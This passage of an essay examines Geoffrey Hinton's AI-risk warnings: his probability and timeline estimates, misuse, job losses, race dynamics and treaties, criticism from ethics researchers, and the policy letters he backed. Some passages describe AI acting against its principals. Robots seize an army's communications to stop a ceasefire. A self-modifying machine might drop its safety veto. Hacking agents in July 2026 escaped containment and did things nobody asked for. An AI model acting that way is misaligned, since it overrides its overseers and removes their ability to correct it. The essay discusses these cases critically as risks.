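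Balogh makes the score a veto because a machine's other rewards might grow. In a simplified case, bringing water is worth 3 and scores 1, while ignoring the request scores 0.2. If the score simply multiplied the reward, the child would ignore the thirsty person once its own task was worth more than 15, since 0.2 × 15 = 3. With a veto, no reward is large enough to make the child ignore the request. In the experiments, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

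That result depends on the child being unable to change the veto or the definition of harm. Once a machine can rewrite its own code, Hinton's proposal needs the machine to choose to keep both, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would. The experiments also did not test a child more capable than its mother.

### The odds

The Spectator asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, and he said he didn't want to give a number. When pressed, he said that if there are two alternatives and you understand very little about what is going on, you should say 50 per cent, which he called a very sloppy summary of Blaise Pascal. Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference.

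The rule is unreliable because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Hinton's two alternatives were that AI kills humanity and that it doesn't. Someone equally ignorant could list three: AI kills everyone, AI takes control but keeps people alive, or people stay in control. The chance of extinction is then one in three. Someone else could split extinction into death by engineered virus, war and starvation, with survival as the fourth possibility, and get 75 per cent. The answers differ even though nobody has any new information. The rule works for a die because the six faces are physically alike, but there is no comparable reason to treat "AI kills humanity" and "AI does not" as equally likely.

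Hinton later settled on 10 to 20 per cent. Neither this figure nor the earlier 50 per cent rested on evidence, so the drop doesn't mean he had found evidence that AI was safer. Egan describes the lower figure as the chance that AI wipes out humans, while Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes it as the chance of societal collapse, which people could survive. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates amount to a "wild guess".

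Huang attacked the figure the following month. He told Klein that it was "not grounded on science", that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific, and that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. Hinton had already more or less conceded the first point. But Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes Huang as saying that there is "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. That claim is much bolder than Hinton's and no better grounded, and Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on.

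Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and cited his earlier advice to stop training radiologists. That forecast did fail, but Hinton has also underestimated AI progress. He told TMTPost that ten years earlier he would have said that a system that could answer any question, at the level of a not very good expert, was about 30 years away, but it took ten. His record is a reason to distrust his forecasts, but not to assume that the truth must be milder than he predicts.

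*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to Huang, given in a new Guardian interview in October, that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that there would be no second chance after a takeover. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that his number is imprecise, because most people would also refuse a bus with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. It does not show that the risk from AI is anywhere near 1 per cent, and it is limited because people who refuse a bus can usually take another. In November he again described the risk without a number, telling Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. He had used the same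 phrase with the Spectator in 2023.

### How soon

Hinton told NPR in May 2023 that he had long thought AI with greater general intelligence than a person was 30 to 50 years away, but that it might now be only five (Allyn, *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*). He told the Spectator "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", or between 2028 and 2043. He again said five to 20 years at Ai4 in 2025, which moved the range to between 2030 and 2045. By October 2026, he told the Guardian that people had only a couple of years to adapt.

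Forecasts from 2026 fall on both sides of his original range. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

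The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, points to a much later date. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047.

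The difference is partly due to the questions asked, since an AI could transform AI research while still falling short in some other occupation. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, about six months before the AI Futures Project's update. That update was a sharp change, because even the author who expected AI to replace the best researchers soonest had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The main evidence for the change was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

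Hinton's view of forecasting should make people cautious about all these dates, including his. He explained his fog comparison more fully to TMTPost. If 100 yards of fog blocks 99 per cent of the light from a car's tail lights, 200 yards blocks 99.99 per cent, so a car that is easy to see at one distance is invisible at twice that. He thinks forecasters have some chance of predicting three years ahead, but that five years is too far and ten much too far. Of these dates, only the AI Futures Project's fall within three years of the forecast.

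## Misuse, competition and the public response

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, whereas an AI takeover could happen without anyone intending harm. On 5 May 2023, the date of the Guardian feature, Hinton discussed AI's dangers with PBS NewsHour in Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. He named fake news, polarisation and job losses, but said that many others were already discussing those, and he wanted to talk about takeover.

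Hinton described other misuses elsewhere that week, most of them political or military. According to Business Insider, he told MIT Technology Review that "bad actors like Putin or DeSantis" wanted AI for winning wars or manipulating electorates. (Ron DeSantis is the governor of Florida.) NextDraft's *Take the Hinton* describes how a politician might use AI to find out what large numbers of people feel, then have it write the messages most likely to move them. At EmTech, Hinton also talked about people who want to build robot soldiers. He later told Bartlett that such robots would be dangerous even if they worked exactly as intended, because powerful countries would find it easier to invade weak ones if they lost robots instead of soldiers, whose deaths make a war unpopular at home.

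By 2025 Hinton was also worried about viruses, telling Bartlett that AI could help a small cult, or one person with a grudge, create a dangerous one without much skill in molecular biology. A government considering such a weapon has to think about retaliation and about infecting its own people, but a cult might not care. Someone would still have to make the virus in a laboratory after designing it, and AI removes that obstacle less easily.

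### A ruler who lets robots set their own subgoals

One of Hinton's examples belongs to both categories. Taylor reports that Hinton asked the BBC to imagine a bad actor like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own subgoals, and the robots then deciding that they needed more power. An army has a good reason to take that risk. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that if you want robots to be good at killing, "you don’t want to micromanage them".

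Suppose a ruler orders his robots to win a war and leaves the method to them. If they kill the people he wants dead, that is misuse. But they might also work out that a ceasefire would prevent them from winning, and seize the army's communications so that he can't order one. They would then be acting against him as well as his enemies, and if nobody could regain control of the communications, a takeover would have begun. Because the same order can lead to either result, the distinction between misuse and takeover works fairly well for classifying outcomes but not for classifying their causes.

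The distinction between the two dangers is still worth keeping, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Perfectly obedient robots would never seize control of communications, but they would carry out any massacre their ruler ordered. Robots that refused to commit massacres would need values their owner could not override, and if those values were flawed, nobody could correct them. Hinton told NewsHour that defence departments would not necessarily make "be nice to people" the first rule, and that some would prefer a rule to kill people of a particular kind.

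### Job losses

Employers who replace staff with software usually do it to save money, not to harm the staff. Hinton told NewsHour that a large rise in productivity ought to help everybody but might help only the rich.

Hinton gave Bartlett the example of his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. With a chatbot drafting the reply, it takes five, so one person can do the work of five. If the number of letters stays the same, four jobs in five disappear, and faster replies don't lead people to write more complaints. No jobs would disappear if demand grew fivefold. Hinton thinks something like this could happen in medicine, because people would use far more health care if it cost less.

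His remedy was for governments to share out the gains. Toronto Life's December 2023 profile *Rage Against the Machine* describes a visit to Downing Street where he told about a dozen of Rishi Sunak's advisers to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. "Just don’t tell Sunak it’s called socialism," he added. A country can adopt such a policy alone, though it may worry about driving companies abroad, whereas Hinton thought that one country slowing AI down by itself would achieve very little.

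### Why restraint by one competitor does little

Brown reports that Hinton told the EmTech audience it might be rational to stop developing AI, but naive to expect that to happen. Under capitalism, he said, nobody can stop Google competing with Microsoft. If Google held back, customers would go to Microsoft and the technology would arrive anyway. Google's record supports him. It had capable chatbots before ChatGPT came out but kept them from the public, then released Bard within four months of ChatGPT's success.

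He gave the Guardian a further reason. Royle quotes him as saying that Google is "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders", which is very different from maximizing it for everyone. That overstates the law, since American courts give directors a lot of freedom to decide what is good for a company, but the pressure from investors and rivals is real.

In the same interview, Hinton called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership of "the means of computation". But he did not want to hand AI to the military either. He said the US defense department surely considers itself the only safe hands for AI, although it is the only group ever to have used nuclear weapons. Public ownership would end the race between companies but not the one between countries. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports that Hinton told CNN that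 if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn’t".

Hinton told the Guardian that he was "not a policy guy" and could see no simple solution. He did propose, on Twitter and on NewsHour, that developers put about as much into keeping AI under control as into making it more powerful. His own argument about competition applies here too, because a company that spends half its budget on safety will tend to fall behind one that spends almost nothing. Even this modest proposal therefore probably needs a rule that binds everyone.

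### Whether the argument rules out a treaty

The competition argument shows that one competitor gains little by stopping alone, but not that all of them would gain little by stopping together. For example, if two countries are developing AI, the chance of a takeover might depend on how many of them race ahead.

| | The other country races | The other country stops |
|---|---|---|
| This country races | 10% | 9% |
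| This country stops | 9% | 2% |

Suppose also that each government would accept up to three extra percentage points of risk to avoid falling behind, or to get ahead. If the other country is racing, stopping would lower the risk by only one point, so the government races. If the other country has stopped, racing would add seven points, so the government stops too. The situation is therefore stable whether both countries race or both stop, and an agreement could move them from racing to stopping.

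The result changes if each government believes the danger is only a tenth of what the table shows. Racing against a country that has stopped then adds only 0.7 points, so each government would want to race whatever the other did and would be tempted to cheat on any treaty. A treaty therefore depends partly on whether governments believe in the risk, so Hinton's public warnings have a practical purpose even though he has no technical remedy.

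Hinton saw some hope for international cooperation against an AI takeover. He told NewsHour that a takeover threatens the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, "just like a global nuclear war", and that countries did work together to make nuclear war less likely. Misuse is harder to prevent through cooperation, because a state that spreads disinformation abroad expects to gain from it.

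For weapons, Hinton suggested something like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* points out that the convention did not stop what investigators found were likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and 2018. But its members destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international inspection, so an agreement can still do a lot of good even if some people break it.

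The largest AI training runs would be hard to hide from treaty inspectors because they need data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts. Once training is over, however, the weights are only a file, and the ease of copying that impressed Hinton would make them hard to track.

### Politicians, Musk and Google

Hinton told the Guardian that he had been getting a request to talk every two minutes since his departure, and that he would speak to Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House. In Toronto Life's account of these conversations, he and Sanders discussed how to punish people who create disinformation with AI. Musk agreed that machines would take control, but thought they would keep people around out of curiosity, which Hinton called "a pretty thin thread for existence to hang on". Musk kept talking until Hinton said he had another meeting.

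In July, before Congress knew, the White House told Hinton that several companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. He declined an invitation to appear before a House committee chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, took him to dinner for two and a half hours. According to Toronto Life, this meeting partly informed the voluntary code of conduct that Trudeau's government then introduced for AI companies. This is the clearest case of Hinton influencing policy in 2023, and it came from the dinner rather than from any one interview.

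Google confirmed that Hinton had retired after ten years overseeing its research team in Toronto, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs" in a statement to CNN quoted in Daily Times' *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*. Dean said the company was learning to understand emerging risks "while also innovating boldly".

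### The criticism from AI ethics researchers

Most of the criticism that month was about Hinton's departure and the publicity around it, but one early response addressed the Guardian interview directly. On 5 May the technology writer Paris Marx quoted the passage about frogs in the newsletter Disconnect and replied that ChatGPT was nowhere near being able to think. Marx also complained that Hinton's focus on an imagined future drew attention away from present problems, such as employers' growing power over employees. Language models have since improved greatly, which weakens the first objection but not the second.

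Former Google employees pressed the second objection hardest. Timnit Gebru had co-led the company's ethical AI team and co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the prejudices they pick up from their training text. In 2020 Google asked its employees to take their names off the paper. Gebru set conditions for doing so, and her employment ended soon afterwards. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

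Her colleague Margaret Mitchell, whom Google forced out after that, criticised Hinton for not speaking up at the time. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes her as saying that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had organised protests at Google against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said she had never seen him at a rally. In her view, anyone who stays silent while a company punishes its critics tacitly endorses it. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker answered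 that present harms threaten the existence of the people who suffer them, though not Hinton's.

Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives examples of such harms. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found that facial analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match and held her for 11 hours.

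Hinton told the magazine that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still considered replacement by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he said those were already happening and people needed to confront them urgently. This explains his silence but doesn't really answer Whittaker's complaint, which was about how such silence affects the people who speak out. Her complaint has no bearing on whether AI could take over.

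Gebru raised a more basic objection in remarks to the Guardian later that May, though she did not name Hinton. She said that talk of models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", and so lets companies avoid blame (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*). The incidents of July 2026 support both Gebru and Hinton, since people were responsible for the hacking tasks and the poor containment, but nobody had asked for everything the agents did.

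When NewsHour asked Hinton about the criticism that he was distracting from other risks, he said he did not want to do that and thought people should be working on those risks too. Whether he did distract from them is partly an empirical question. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and Hinton's first hire at Google's Toronto laboratory, told Toronto Life that if people think AI might kill everybody in a few years, "it’s really hard to talk about anything else".

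Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public, but weaker evidence about politicians and research funders, who have to choose how to divide limited time and money.

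### The letters and laws he backed

Opinion was already shifting when Hinton gave his warnings. That March, more than 1,100 people, including Musk, had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, nevertheless told Toronto Life that Hinton's public change of mind was a "thunderclap", referring to the change as a whole rather than to the Guardian interview.

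Hinton did not support the pause, which he told Reuters was "utterly unrealistic". On 30 May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, along with more than 350 others, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it did not commit signatories to any specific action. Its one sentence declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

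In a more specific letter that October, he and 23 other experts asked leading laboratories to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics. They also asked governments to register large AI systems, require reports of dangerous behaviour and protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection would also have helped people in Gebru's position, so the two camps wanted some of the same rules.

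In 2024 Hinton supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have protected whistleblowers and required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Because the bill covered every such developer doing business in the state, no company would have fallen behind a rival by complying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that a law aimed at the largest ones might give people a false sense of security.

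In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton had earlier told NewsHour that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". The two positions are compatible if the ban applies only to systems far beyond human ability and leaves useful medical AI alone, but it may be hard to say in advance which projects the ban would cover.

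On 16 September 2026 Hinton addressed a private briefing for senators of both parties, which Bernie Sanders had called to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). The other speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act.

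He wanted independent evaluators to test models. According to Ma, he said the senators responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration's safety checks on medicines. Hinton thought regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, which is hard to reconcile with the ban he had signed a year earlier. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, have proposed their own ban, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

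In the containment letter of 13 October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for less. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack and to record containment failures, Constantin reports. Countries could agree to this without giving up the race, so it is easier to accept than a ban but would do less to slow them down. The record of failures might matter more in the long run, because it could give governments that doubt the danger a reason to accept stricter limits.
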